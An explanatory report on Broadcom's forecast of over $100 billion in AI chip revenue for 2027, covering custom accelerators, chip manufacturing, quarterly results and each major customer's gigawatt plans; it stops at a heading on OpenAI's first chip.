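# Broadcom's forecast of more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue for 2027

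## What does Broadcom sell to companies that build AI?

Broadcom is an American technology company that designs semiconductors and sells software for corporate data centers. Its AI business develops processors with individual customers, including Google and OpenAI, and sells the networking chips that connect processors inside a data center. Broadcom calls the sales of both "AI semiconductor revenue." On March 4, 2026, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. Broadcom (2026) reported the same day that AI revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter ending February 1, so reaching $100 billion in a year would require quarterly revenue to average about three times as much. Total revenue in that quarter was $19.3 billion, including $6.8 billion from software such as VMware, which companies use to run private clouds.

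### What an accelerator does

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the weights, repeatedly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a user's question. Both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and an accelerator is a processor with circuits that do thousands of the individual multiplications at once. Google calls its accelerators tensor processing units, or TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix unit of the 2017 version as a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders that performs 32,768 operations in every tick of its clock.

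Much of the interest in custom chips comes from how inference uses memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes the whole question in parallel, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In "decode", the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again and use them only once.

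The weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fill 140 gigabytes. Google's 2025 Ironwood chip reads 7,300 gigabytes a second from its memory, so one chip reading all the weights for each token could write at most about 52 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users with each read of the weights. But every conversation also needs its own cache of intermediate results, which for a model of this shape would reach 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Moving data also takes energy. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching one 64-bit number from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap has not narrowed as fast as transistors have improved.

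### Custom accelerators and GPUs

Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those come from Nvidia. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80 percent of the industry's accelerator revenue. Nvidia sells the same GPU to many buyers, so it has to run all their different workloads. Broadcom uses the term XPU for the alternative, an accelerator that serves one customer's workloads.

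A designer who knows which models a chip will run can leave out circuits those models never use and balance arithmetic, memory and networking to suit them. OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño, the first chip it developed with Broadcom, reduces data movement and balances resources so that the chip runs closer to its theoretical peak. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, some AI companies design their own chips to lower costs and to have an alternative to Nvidia.

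It is hard to say how much a custom chip saves. Jouppi and colleagues, all of whom work at Google, reported that Google's first TPU delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the GPUs of its day on inference. That figure is not a good guide to savings in 2026, because most other accelerators now have the TPU's main features, including the grid of multipliers and the fast memory beside the processor. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compared rented TPUs with rented GPUs on one of Google's open models. A short round of extra training cost $56 on TPUs and $119 on GPUs. An hour of serving the model cost nearly the same on either ($21.52 and $22.12), although with contexts of about 4,000 tokens the TPUs produced 66 percent more text in that hour. One training run plus a full day of serving cost only 12 percent less on TPUs. These are the prices Google sets for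 its cloud customers, and they may not reflect what the chips cost Google.

Custom chips give up flexibility to achieve this saving. Nvidia's Rubin processors handle both training and inference, whereas Jalapeño does only inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). Designing, manufacturing and deploying an accelerator also takes two to three years, and the models may have changed by the time it arrives. Skeptics raised this objection to Google's TPU from the start. The Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, appeared in 2017, after TPU v2 was already in service, yet by 2026 it accounted for 74 percent of the training workload on TPUs, which still had the same basic chip layout. This is good evidence that a chip built for matrix multiplication in general can stay useful as models change, but weaker evidence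 for a chip with a narrower purpose, such as Jalapeño.

Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are the better choice where the work is stable and the volume is high. High volume is needed to recover the cost of designing the chip, so the business has only a few very large customers.

### How a custom chip gets made

The customer first designs the architecture, which sets what the processing cores do, which number formats they handle, how much memory they need and how the chips will exchange data. OpenAI's own engineers did this work for Jalapeño, at OpenAI's expense. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) likewise credits OpenAI with the core design and Broadcom with knowledge of connectivity and other areas.

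Broadcom's engineers then turn the architecture into a physical design, a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can produce and that will run at the intended speed and power. The layout includes circuit blocks that Broadcom has already developed. One is the SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which gathers data from many slow parallel wires inside the chip, sends it out as a very fast stream over a few wires, and spreads it out again at the other end. Another is the interface to the memory. A 2024 Reuters report carried by ThePrint says Broadcom fine-tunes designs for manufacturing and supplies the parts that move information on and off the chip quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs* notes that this lets customers concentrate on the processing cores. The Reuters report on Jalapeño adds that a customer may find this intellectual property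 difficult to replicate in-house.

This division often appears in the chip's physical layout. According to Electronic Design, the accelerator cores in Broadcom's newer packages usually sit on one or more dies (separate pieces of silicon) made with the most advanced manufacturing process, while the SerDes, the memory interfaces and some of the on-chip memory sit on another.

Tape-out comes next, when the finished design goes to the factory. OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, citing Reuters, reports that this typically costs tens of millions of dollars and that the finished chip takes about six months to arrive. If the first samples have a serious fault, the designers must correct it and repeat the tape-out. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who tested the chip, say it took about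 16 months, but they count from when OpenAI began hiring the team.

Broadcom has no factory for these chips, so it orders them from a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. In practice, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2025 (*Form 10-K*), TSMC made about 95 percent of the wafers that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers.

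The bare silicon then needs packaging. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips and has to sit beside the processor for data to travel fast enough. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and memory lie side by side on a thin connecting layer called an interposer, which rests on a substrate that links the assembly to the circuit board. An Ironwood package holds two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. Broadcom (2024) announced a method that also stacks dies on top of one another, with a lead product that has four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM stacks. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply Broadcom with memory.

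Once samples work, TSMC and the packaging firms start volume production. The chips then go onto boards, and the boards go into racks. Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, does this assembly for OpenAI. Broadcom sometimes sells the complete rack itself, as it does with Google's TPUs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Under the usual arrangement, the customer pays Broadcom for finished chips or racks, and Broadcom uses that money to pay TSMC, the packagers and the memory makers. Broadcom's revenue from an XPU therefore includes the cost of making it, including the HBM, so revenue alone is a poor measure of how much the company earns from its own work. Tan told Reuters in June 2026 that memory makes the profit margin on custom chips lower than on some other products, such as networking switches. Broadcom would lose much of this revenue from a customer that dealt with the foundry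 directly, even if that customer still licensed some circuit blocks from Broadcom.

### Networking chips

Thousands of accelerators have to exchange results constantly while they train one model, and a large model in service may also run on many chips. Broadcom sells the parts that carry this traffic, including switches, which direct data between machines, adapters, which connect a server to the network, and optical components, which send data over glass fiber. Most of these parts use Ethernet, an open standard, so they are not tied to one customer's processor. They are used in scale-up networks, which join accelerators within a rack or tight cluster, and scale-out networks, which join the racks. OpenAI's system uses Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips alongside Jalapeño. XPUs still bring in more revenue than networking, at 73 percent of AI revenue in the quarter to August 2, 2026, according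 to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's September earnings call.

### The TPU and Broadcom's way into the business

Google considered building its own chip for neural networks as early as 2006. According to Google Cloud, the matter became urgent in 2013, when the company realized that the networks' computing demands could require it to double its number of data centers. Google took the first TPU from design to deployment in 15 months and began using it internally in 2015. That chip only did inference, but TPU v2, which followed in 2017, could also train models.

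Google did most of the design work on these chips, and Broadcom did varying amounts of the later-stage work, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, which covers the line up to TPUv5. TSMC manufactured all of them. How Broadcom got the job is poorly documented. Today's Broadcom is the former Avago, which bought the chipmaker LSI in 2014 and later took over Broadcom Corporation and its name. A reader commenting on an article by the newsletter writer Babbage claims that Google would have been working with LSI in 2013, and that LSI's custom-design division became the core of the present AI business. A poster on the industry forum SemiWiki says Google chose Avago because its SerDes was the best available at the time. These claims are hearsay but plausible, since Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor group, came from LSI.

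In April 2026 Google extended the partnership to 2031, though Broadcom is no longer its only partner on the TPU. Broadcom supplies the 8i version of the eighth generation, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, supplies the 8t.

### Fiscal years, forecasts and orders

Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31, which gives these dates:

| Fiscal year | First day | Last day |
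|---|---|---|
| 2025 | November 4, 2024 | November 2, 2025 |
| 2026 | November 3, 2025 | November 1, 2026 |
| 2027 | November 2, 2026 | October 31, 2027 |
| 2028 | November 1, 2027 | October 29, 2028 |

So fiscal 2027 includes the last two months of calendar 2026 and excludes the last two of calendar 2027. If sales are rising fast, revenue will be higher for calendar 2027 than for fiscal 2027. Broadcom reports results about a month after each quarter ends, and its results for the quarter that ended on November 1, 2026 are due on December 9.

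Each time Broadcom reports results, it also issues guidance, its estimate for the quarter already under way. In December 2025 it forecast $8.2 billion of AI revenue for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and the actual figure was $8.4 billion. The company describes guidance as only an estimate of what it believes it can achieve as of the date of issue, and accepts no obligation to update it.

Bookings are the orders that arrive in a period. Backlog is all orders not yet delivered. It grows with bookings and shrinks when Broadcom ships the goods and records the revenue, or when customers cancel. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* quotes Tan on two orders from Anthropic, one of $10 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 and another of $11 billion in the fourth. The second order, booked in autumn 2025 for delivery in late 2026, turns into revenue about a year after the booking.

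Tan uses "line of sight", which has no accounting definition, for revenue that he expects from customers' plans, whether or not they have placed the orders. He has some basis for his expectations, since a customer that wants a new XPU must involve Broadcom long before the first delivery. But the plans are not binding, and Broadcom warns in its annual report that "winning a product design does not guarantee sales to a customer", and that even customers who have agreed to specific quantities sometimes buy less than it expects. Since an XPU suits only the company that ordered it, Broadcom may be unable to sell the leftover chips to anyone else.

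## What did Broadcom report and forecast in March 2026?

On March 4, 2026, Broadcom published its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and its guidance for the following quarter, then held a conference call with analysts. Tan gave the forecast of more than $100 billion only on the call, so it does not appear in the written release.

### The first-quarter results

Revenue in the quarter ending February 1 was $19.311 billion, 29 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the figures in this table come from the release, but the guidance for the two segments comes from the call, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026).

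| | Quarter to February 1, 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Guidance for the quarter to May 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $19.3 billion | +29% | $22.0 billion |
| Semiconductors | $12.5 billion | +52% | $14.8 billion |
| AI part of semiconductors | $8.4 billion | +106% | $10.7 billion |
| Software | $6.8 billion | +1% | $7.2 billion |

AI revenue rose by about $4.3 billion from a year earlier and total revenue by $4.4 billion, so AI accounted for nearly all of Broadcom's growth. Its non-AI chips brought in about $4.1 billion, roughly the same as a year before.

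Broadcom's accounts have only two segments, semiconductors and software. Management reports the AI part of the semiconductor segment separately, but the income statement has no line for it. In one statement in the release, Tan called the first-quarter figure "AI revenue" and the next quarter's "AI semiconductor revenue", apparently meaning the same thing.

Net income was $7.35 billion, up 34 percent. Without a one-time gain of $315 million from the reversal of a tax charge on the VMware acquisition, it would have risen about 28 percent. Broadcom's adjusted net income was $10.2 billion, which excludes, among other things, $2.2 billion of employees' stock-based pay and $2.0 billion of amortization, the gradual writing down of assets from past acquisitions.

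Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, was $8.0 billion, or 41 percent of revenue. Broadcom spent only $250 million on property and equipment, largely because TSMC and other suppliers own the factories that make its AI chips.

The guidance of $10.7 billion implied that AI revenue would be about 140 percent higher than a year earlier. In June, Broadcom (2026) reported $10.8 billion of AI revenue and $22.187 billion of total revenue for that quarter, each a little under 1 percent above guidance. These results don't help much in judging the 2027 forecast, because by early March, a month into the quarter, Broadcom would already have had orders for nearly everything it was going to ship by May 3. It could not have been as certain about chips for late 2027.

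### What Tan forecast

Tan told analysts that Broadcom had line of sight to "AI revenue from chips, just chips, in excess of $100 billion in 2027". He based this on the plans of six customers, and he said Broadcom had secured the supplies it needed. Answering a question later in the call, he said revenue would be "significantly" above $100 billion.

The words "just chips" matter because Broadcom also sells complete racks. A rack's price includes power supplies, cooling equipment and other parts that Broadcom buys from other companies, so rack sales could raise revenue without any increase in the number of chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026), Tan said the figure was "pretty much all based on chips" and gave XPUs, switch chips and DSPs as examples. DSPs, or digital signal processors, clean up signals on fast data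 links.

Tan therefore seems to have excluded most of the other hardware in a rack, though "pretty much all" allows for some exceptions. The figure presumably includes the memory inside each XPU package, as Broadcom's XPU revenue normally does.

The forecast also excludes software and non-AI chips. CRN summarized it as more than $100 billion "in chip sales by 2027", which is less precise than Tan's statement. If Broadcom's non-AI chip sales stayed at about $4 billion a quarter, $100 billion in AI chip revenue would bring its total chip revenue to about $116 billion.

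"In excess of" sets a checkable minimum of $100 billion for AI revenue, but "significantly" doesn't specify how much higher revenue would be. By September, Broadcom expected about $115 billion for fiscal 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*, a summary of that month's call.

In March, Tan also didn't say whether "2027" meant the calendar year or Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends two months earlier. In June, the company specified fiscal 2027. If revenue doubles every year, $100 billion in calendar 2027 would correspond to only about $89 billion in fiscal 2027. The June wording therefore made the forecast noticeably more demanding for anyone who had read "2027" as the calendar year.

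Broadcom's forecast of more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue for 2027 was much less formal than the written outlook in its March release, which runs only through May 3, 2026. The outlook gives approximate figures for total revenue and profit margin, and Tan's statement adds one for AI revenue.

### How large an increase this requires

At the first-quarter rate, AI revenue would come to $33.6 billion a year. Tan forecast that AI chips alone would bring in more than $100 billion in 2027, over one and a half times Broadcom's total revenue in fiscal 2025, which was $63.9 billion including software.

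Tan was in effect forecasting that AI revenue would keep growing for almost two more years at slightly above its recent annual rate. If AI revenue grew by the same percentage every quarter from $8.4 billion, it would have to grow by about 21 percent a quarter to reach $100 billion in fiscal 2027, rising from $18 billion in the first quarter of that year to $33 billion in the last. That is about 117 percent a year. Broadcom had just reported annual growth of 106 percent, and its guidance implied a 27 percent rise in the next quarter.

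The same percentage growth becomes harder to achieve as the business gets bigger. Broadcom forecast $2.3 billion more AI revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 than in the first. To reach $100 billion at a steady growth rate, it would have to bring in almost $6 billion more in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 than in the quarter before. Broadcom's suppliers would have to make the additional chips, and its customers would need the buildings and electricity to run them.

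### What analysts had feared

Broadcom's shares had fallen 8.3 percent in 2026 by the close on March 4, according to Stocktwits' *Broadcom Stock Rises On AI-Powered Beat, But VMware-Led Software Growth Slows Sharply*. Software was one concern, because many investors thought AI models might replace some of the programs that large companies buy. A fund that holds software shares had lost 19 percent since the start of the year. Broadcom's software revenue was $6.8 billion, below the $7.02 billion analysts had expected. Tan replied that AI would not disrupt VMware and that its revenue had grown 13 percent.

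Analysts also worried that Broadcom might lose customers. Some had reported that Meta's custom accelerator, MTIA, was in trouble, but Tan denied this on the call and said Broadcom was already shipping the chip. Losing one large buyer would have a big effect, since Broadcom (2026) estimated in its filing for the quarter that its five largest end customers accounted for about 50 percent of total revenue, up from 40 percent a year earlier. The AI business had made the company more dependent on a few buyers, and a forecast of $100 billion from six XPU customers and the buyers of its networking chips implied that this dependence would continue.

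Profit margins were another concern, because custom accelerators have lower margins than Broadcom's software. Broadcom forecast an adjusted EBITDA margin of 68 percent for the second quarter, the same as in the first quarter and above the 66 percent analysts had expected. Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and it also leaves out the expense of paying employees in stock. The forecast was reassuring about the second quarter, but AI chips would make up a much larger share of sales at $100 billion a year, which could lower the margin.

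Finally, analysts wondered whether the largest technology companies would keep spending so much. Reuters' *Broadcom rallies as it touts more than $100 billion* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and similar companies were expected to spend more than $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Broadcom warned in the filing that the upturn in the chip industry "may not be sustainable" and that some AI customers might be unable to pay for the equipment they needed. Tan's forecast partly addressed this concern by showing what customers were planning, but customers short of money can change their plans.

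### How the share price reacted

Broadcom's shares rose after the announcement. SiliconANGLE reported a gain of 4 percent in after-hours trading on March 4, while Stocktwits reported 5.3 percent, probably because they checked the price at different times. Reuters reported a gain of about 7 percent before the market opened on March 5, which would still have left the shares about 2 percent below where they started the year.

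Broadcom released so much news at once that it is hard to say how much of the rise in its shares was due to the $100 billion forecast. The first-quarter results probably contributed little, because revenue was only about $0.1 billion above analysts' expectations. The guidance of $22 billion was a bigger surprise. It was 7 percent above the average estimate of $20.56 billion, and the guidance for semiconductors alone was 13 percent above. Reuters attributed the jump on March 5 to the 2027 forecast, which is plausible, but the strong guidance would probably have lifted the shares without it.

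Broadcom's shares closed at $327.08 at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026), close to the average of $326.05 that the company paid to buy back shares in February. Between those dates, Broadcom went from having no public forecast for 2027 to expecting about $115 billion. Investors may doubt that AI revenue will last or be profitable enough, or they may have already been expecting strong growth in February. It is impossible to tell from the price alone which explanation is right.

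### The share buyback

Broadcom also announced on March 4 that its board had authorized the company to buy back up to $10 billion of its own shares by December 31, 2026. A buyback reduces the number of shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. Broadcom "is not obligated to repurchase any specific amount" and may suspend or end the program at any time, according to the release.

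The $10 billion buyback was small for a company of Broadcom's size. At the price Broadcom paid in February, it would buy about 31 million shares, less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.7 billion in existence. In the first quarter, Broadcom had already bought 23 million shares for $7.85 billion under an earlier program and paid $3.1 billion in dividends. The total of $10.9 billion exceeded its free cash flow by $2.9 billion. Yet the average number of shares was 46 million higher than a year earlier, probably because Broadcom pays its employees partly in stock.

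As of August 2, Broadcom had not used any of the new $10 billion. Its later filings give the following record:

| Period in fiscal 2026 | Spent on buybacks | Still authorized at the end |
|---|---|---|
| November 3 to February 1 | $7.85 billion | $0.7 billion |
| February 2 to March 1 | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion |
| March 2 to May 3 | None | $10.1 billion |
| May 4 to August 2 | None | $10.1 billion |

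Broadcom made the February purchases under the earlier program, according to its second-quarter filing, and stopped them before the March announcement. Its cash flow statement published in September shows no purchases in the third quarter either (Broadcom, 2026).

Broadcom had the money, since its operations generated $24.7 billion between February 2 and August 2. It used $6.9 billion of this to repay debt and $6.2 billion to pay dividends, and its cash rose from $14.2 billion to $24.0 billion. It may have wanted a larger reserve because in June it agreed to back a customer's lease payments on AI racks.

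The results due on December 9 will show whether Broadcom bought back any shares between August 3 and November 1. The buyback authorization expires three weeks after the results, but the board extended the previous program by a year and could do so again.

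## Who is expected to buy $100 billion of chips?

Broadcom develops XPUs for six customers. Tan has named Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not the other two. He gives most of the customers' plans in gigawatts of electrical power for the data centers that the chips will fill.

The table compares what Broadcom told analysts about each customer on its three calls. The June statements come from MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and the September ones from a transcript by Stock Alarm (2026).

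| Customer | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Growth in 2026, "even stronger demand" from 2027 | Long-term agreement, "very substantial" in dollars | "Multi-tens of billions" of dollars of TPUs a year |
| Anthropic | 1 GW in 2026, more than 3 GW in 2027 | More than 1 GW in 2026, another 5 GW beginning in 2027 | 1 GW in 2026, another 5 GW in 2027, another 10 GW in 2028 |
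| OpenAI | One of the six customers | Contract for 1.3 GW in 2027 | 1.3 GW in 2027, more than 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | Chips already shipping | 3 GW through 2028, with the first 1 GW ordered | 3 GW through 2028, over three generations of chip |
| Two unnamed customers | "Strong shipments" in 2026 | First shipments in late 2026, $6 billion of orders | Nothing specific |
| All six in 2027 | About 10 GW | About 10 GW | About 10 GW, by an analyst's addition |

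Anthropic's figure for 2027 rose from more than 3 gigawatts to 5, but the total stayed at about 10. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research asked Tan in June whether the total was different, and Tan replied that "nothing has changed". Either Broadcom now expected less from its other customers, or its March figure for Anthropic was well below what it expected at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI now account for 6.3 of the 10 gigawatts, which leaves less than 4 for Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers combined.

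Tan also said shipments would be heavier in the second half of 2027. If he meant the calendar year, some of the 10 gigawatts will count toward fiscal 2028, which begins on November 1, 2027.

### Google's long-term agreement

Tan says Google has developed TPUs with Broadcom for about ten years, and its demand carries over from one generation of the chip to the next. In March, he expected strong demand for Ironwood, the seventh generation, during 2026, and more for its successors from 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. In the quarter to August 2, Broadcom delivered Ironwood in high volume and began production shipments of the TPU 8i, which has more memory and bandwidth. Broadcom is already developing the TPUs it expects to sell Google in 2028 and 2029.

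On April 6, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs. The second is a "Supply Assurance Agreement" for networking and other components in Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". Tom's Hardware interprets the 2031 date as applying to the components. If that is right, the filing does not show how long Google has promised to keep buying TPUs.

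Blayne Curtis, an analyst at Jefferies, asked in June whether Google had committed to a fixed amount or to a share of its chips. Tan described a commitment in dollars and said he expected "some diversity of sources" for Google, which already buys one version of its newest TPU from MediaTek. A dollar commitment gives Broadcom some protection if MediaTek wins more of the designs, but it doesn't guarantee that Broadcom's sales will keep pace with Google's spending.

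In September, Tan was a little more specific and put Broadcom's planned TPU deliveries to Google at "multi-tens of billions of dollars" a year for several years. Taken literally, that means at least $20 billion a year, but it could mean two or three times as much.

### How Anthropic buys Google's chips

Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI models, can get Google's TPUs in two ways. It can rent them from Google Cloud, in which case Google owns the machines, or get them through Broadcom under a collaboration among the three companies. Broadcom already turns Google's architecture into a physical chip and orders its production, so it can have more of the same chips made for Anthropic. "We were the ones providing the chips to Anthropic," Tan told analysts in June.

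Google presumably earns something from these sales because the design is partly its own, but Anthropic's announcement of the deal does not include a price or the terms between Google and Broadcom. Anthropic does not necessarily own the hardware. Broadcom arranged for outside investors to buy the racks for the first gigawatt and lease them to Anthropic.

Anthropic placed two orders in 2025, worth a total of $21 billion, for the gigawatt that Broadcom is supplying in 2026. Tan did not name Anthropic as the buyer of the first order until December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

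Broadcom's figures for the following years have changed several times. According to the April filing, Anthropic would get access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", as part of a larger amount of TPU capacity it had committed to. In June, Tan put the April agreement at 5 gigawatts, also beginning in 2027. By September he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 gigawatts "in 2027", much faster than the filing requires.

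Tan did not explain the additional 1.5 gigawatts. Anthropic may have asked for more after April, or Tan may have included TPUs that Anthropic will use through Google Cloud. Tom's Hardware noted from the filing that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on its continued commercial performance.

Anthropic (2026) confirmed the agreement on the day of the filing and called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". It expected "multiple gigawatts" to come online "starting in 2027", which supports a large commitment but not Tan's figure of 5 gigawatts in one year. The commercial condition probably did not look hard to meet at the time, since Anthropic reported that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

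Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and to stay the largest in 2028, a year for which he says he has "clear line of sight" to another 10 gigawatts. OpenAI would be second in 2028, so Google, for which Broadcom developed its first TPUs, would drop to third even though Tan expects its purchases to grow. In September, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not taking more when it says it is short of supply. Tan talked about the two AI labs in his answer but did not explain why.

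Arya also asked how Tan could be certain of the labs' orders, since the labs often rely on cloud companies that may prefer other chips. Tan conceded that this was true in the short term, but he expects both labs to run their own data centers eventually. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider. Anthropic could therefore use another supplier's chips for a larger share of its growth without rebuilding its technology from scratch.

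### Meta's MTIA chips

In March, Tan denied that Meta's MTIA program was in trouble. His denial is weak evidence because Broadcom is the supplier, especially as he gave no order or quantity.

In June, Tan said that Meta had agreed in April to take several generations of MTIA and that Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Meta had already ordered the first gigawatt, including Broadcom's networking chips, for delivery from the second half of 2027. An order of that size makes it unlikely that Meta was about to abandon the program, although it doesn't rule out earlier delays or technical problems.

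Tan's dates refer to different generations of the MTIA chip. In September he expected production shipments of one generation in the quarter ending November 1, 2026. Meta would use it for inference and for recommendation, which means choosing the posts and advertisements each user sees. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations by the end of 2027.

The order for the first gigawatt may add little to fiscal 2027 revenue. If deliveries start in July 2027 or later, Broadcom will have at most four months to record revenue from them before the fiscal year ends. The other 2 gigawatts are further off, and in September Tan claimed only "line of sight" to all 3 gigawatts.

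### The two customers without names

Tan's statements about the two unnamed customers are somewhat inconsistent. In March he expected "strong shipments" to them in 2026. Three months later he said shipments would begin in late 2026 and accelerate into 2027, and that the two had placed orders totaling $6 billion.

The June version fits Tan's earlier statements better. In December 2025 he announced an unnamed fifth XPU customer with a $1 billion order for delivery toward the end of calendar 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. If that customer is one of the two, late shipments were the plan all along, and "strong shipments" in March overstated what were at most a few weeks' deliveries. Alternatively, Broadcom may have been shipping an older product to one of the two in March and have meant a new chip in June. Or the schedule may have slipped between the two calls, which would matter most for the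 2027 forecast.

No analyst asked Tan about the discrepancy in June or September. In September he went through the other four customers one by one and called them "just simply going to be huge", but he gave no separate figures for these two.

Even if Broadcom delivered the entire $6 billion in fiscal 2027, it would be only about 5 percent of the $115 billion that the company now expects. The customers' orders have also grown, assuming that the $1 billion order is part of the $6 billion. The discrepancy matters more as a reason to be cautious about Tan's wording, because "strong shipments" sounded like business already well under way, but the shipments had still not started three months later.

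### Contracts, orders and plans

Broadcom has to report the value of certain firm contracts that it has not yet fulfilled. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to May 3 puts this at about $164.6 billion, including a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators that an unnamed customer signed during the quarter. Google is the most likely customer, because its April agreement falls within the quarter and Tan described it as a large commitment in dollars, but Anthropic and Meta also reached agreements with Broadcom that month.

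The $164.6 billion includes multiyear software contracts and excludes contracts that originally ran for a year or less, so it does not measure AI orders and probably misses many ordinary chip orders. Broadcom expected to record about 30 percent of it, or $49 billion, as revenue in the 12 months to early May 2027. Its AI revenue in the first half of that period alone should be about $38 billion, if the quarter to November 1 matched guidance. Customers have therefore made very large commitments for later years, but these firm contracts cannot account for the fiscal 2027 forecast on their own.

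Shorter orders fill part of the gap. In the quarter to May 3, Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders and shipped $10.8 billion. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why bookings were so far ahead of sales, Tan said customers were ordering early because they also had to line up memory, electricity and buildings. The bookings were "not for immediate delivery", and some customers would accept later dates than they had asked for. The orders are therefore good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of when the revenue will arrive.

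Tan calls OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 a "contractual commitment", and Meta has ordered its first gigawatt. Anthropic has signed a conditional agreement for 3.5 gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts for Anthropic and more than 5 for OpenAI in 2028 are plans, and they make up about three-quarters of the 20 gigawatts Rasgon added up for that year. Some plans may have become contracts since September. On October 26, Broadcom took on a potential liability of about $43 billion to back leases on custom AI racks, according to Equibles' *AVGO · Broadcom Inc* (2026).

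Rasgon's totals for 2027 and 2028 added up to 30 gigawatts. Tan accepted that sum but said Broadcom's revenue outlook assumed "somewhat less" would go into production by the end of fiscal 2028. He doubted that every data center would be ready in time.

### The risk of relying on so few customers

Broadcom estimated that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45 percent of total revenue in the quarter to May 3, compared with 40 percent a year earlier. Total revenue includes software and non-AI chips, so AI revenue is probably far more concentrated. The company warned that losing any of the five, or a significant drop in demand from one, could materially harm its results.

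A single distributor accounted for 42 percent of revenue in the same quarter, up from 29 percent. Distributors resell chips, so this figure doesn't show who the final users are, but it does mean that Broadcom relies on one company to pay a large share of its invoices.

The 2027 forecast would increase Broadcom's dependence on Anthropic in particular, which accounts for about half of the planned gigawatts. As a rough estimate, $115 billion spread evenly over 10 gigawatts is $11.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, if Anthropic took the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing instead of 5, AI revenue would fall by about $17 billion to $98 billion, below the original forecast of more than $100 billion. The real effect could be smaller, because Broadcom's outlook already allows for some late deployments, and another customer might want the TPUs.

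Google is the obvious candidate to take leftover TPUs, since it and Anthropic use the same chip. Leftover stock is therefore a less serious problem for TPUs than for an accelerator such as Jalapeño or MTIA. But a fault or production delay in the TPU 8i would hold up deliveries to both companies at the same time.

Tan regards the small number of customers as an advantage. He argued in June that only a few companies develop the leading AI models, and that businesses that want AI mostly buy it from them instead of installing their own accelerators. These customers plan years ahead and order early, which Tan said had extended Broadcom's view of demand from 2027 to 2028 in three months. Broadcom also reviews each customer's sites and power supply before it includes the chips in its outlook, which would be impractical with hundreds of buyers. "I'm so glad we have only 6 customers to deal with,"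 Tan told analysts in September, after listing everything that can delay a data center.

He is probably right that Broadcom can see its demand more clearly this way than most chipmakers can, because knowing which buildings will hold its chips is a better basis for a forecast than extrapolating from past sales. But customers can still change their plans, and Broadcom warns in its own filing that large AI customers sometimes delay orders. If it had hundreds of unrelated buyers, some of those changes would cancel out. Its four named customers are all counting on rapid growth in AI use by people and businesses, so if that growth slowed, several of them could cut their orders at once.

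## What is OpenAI's first custom chip, and when does it ship?

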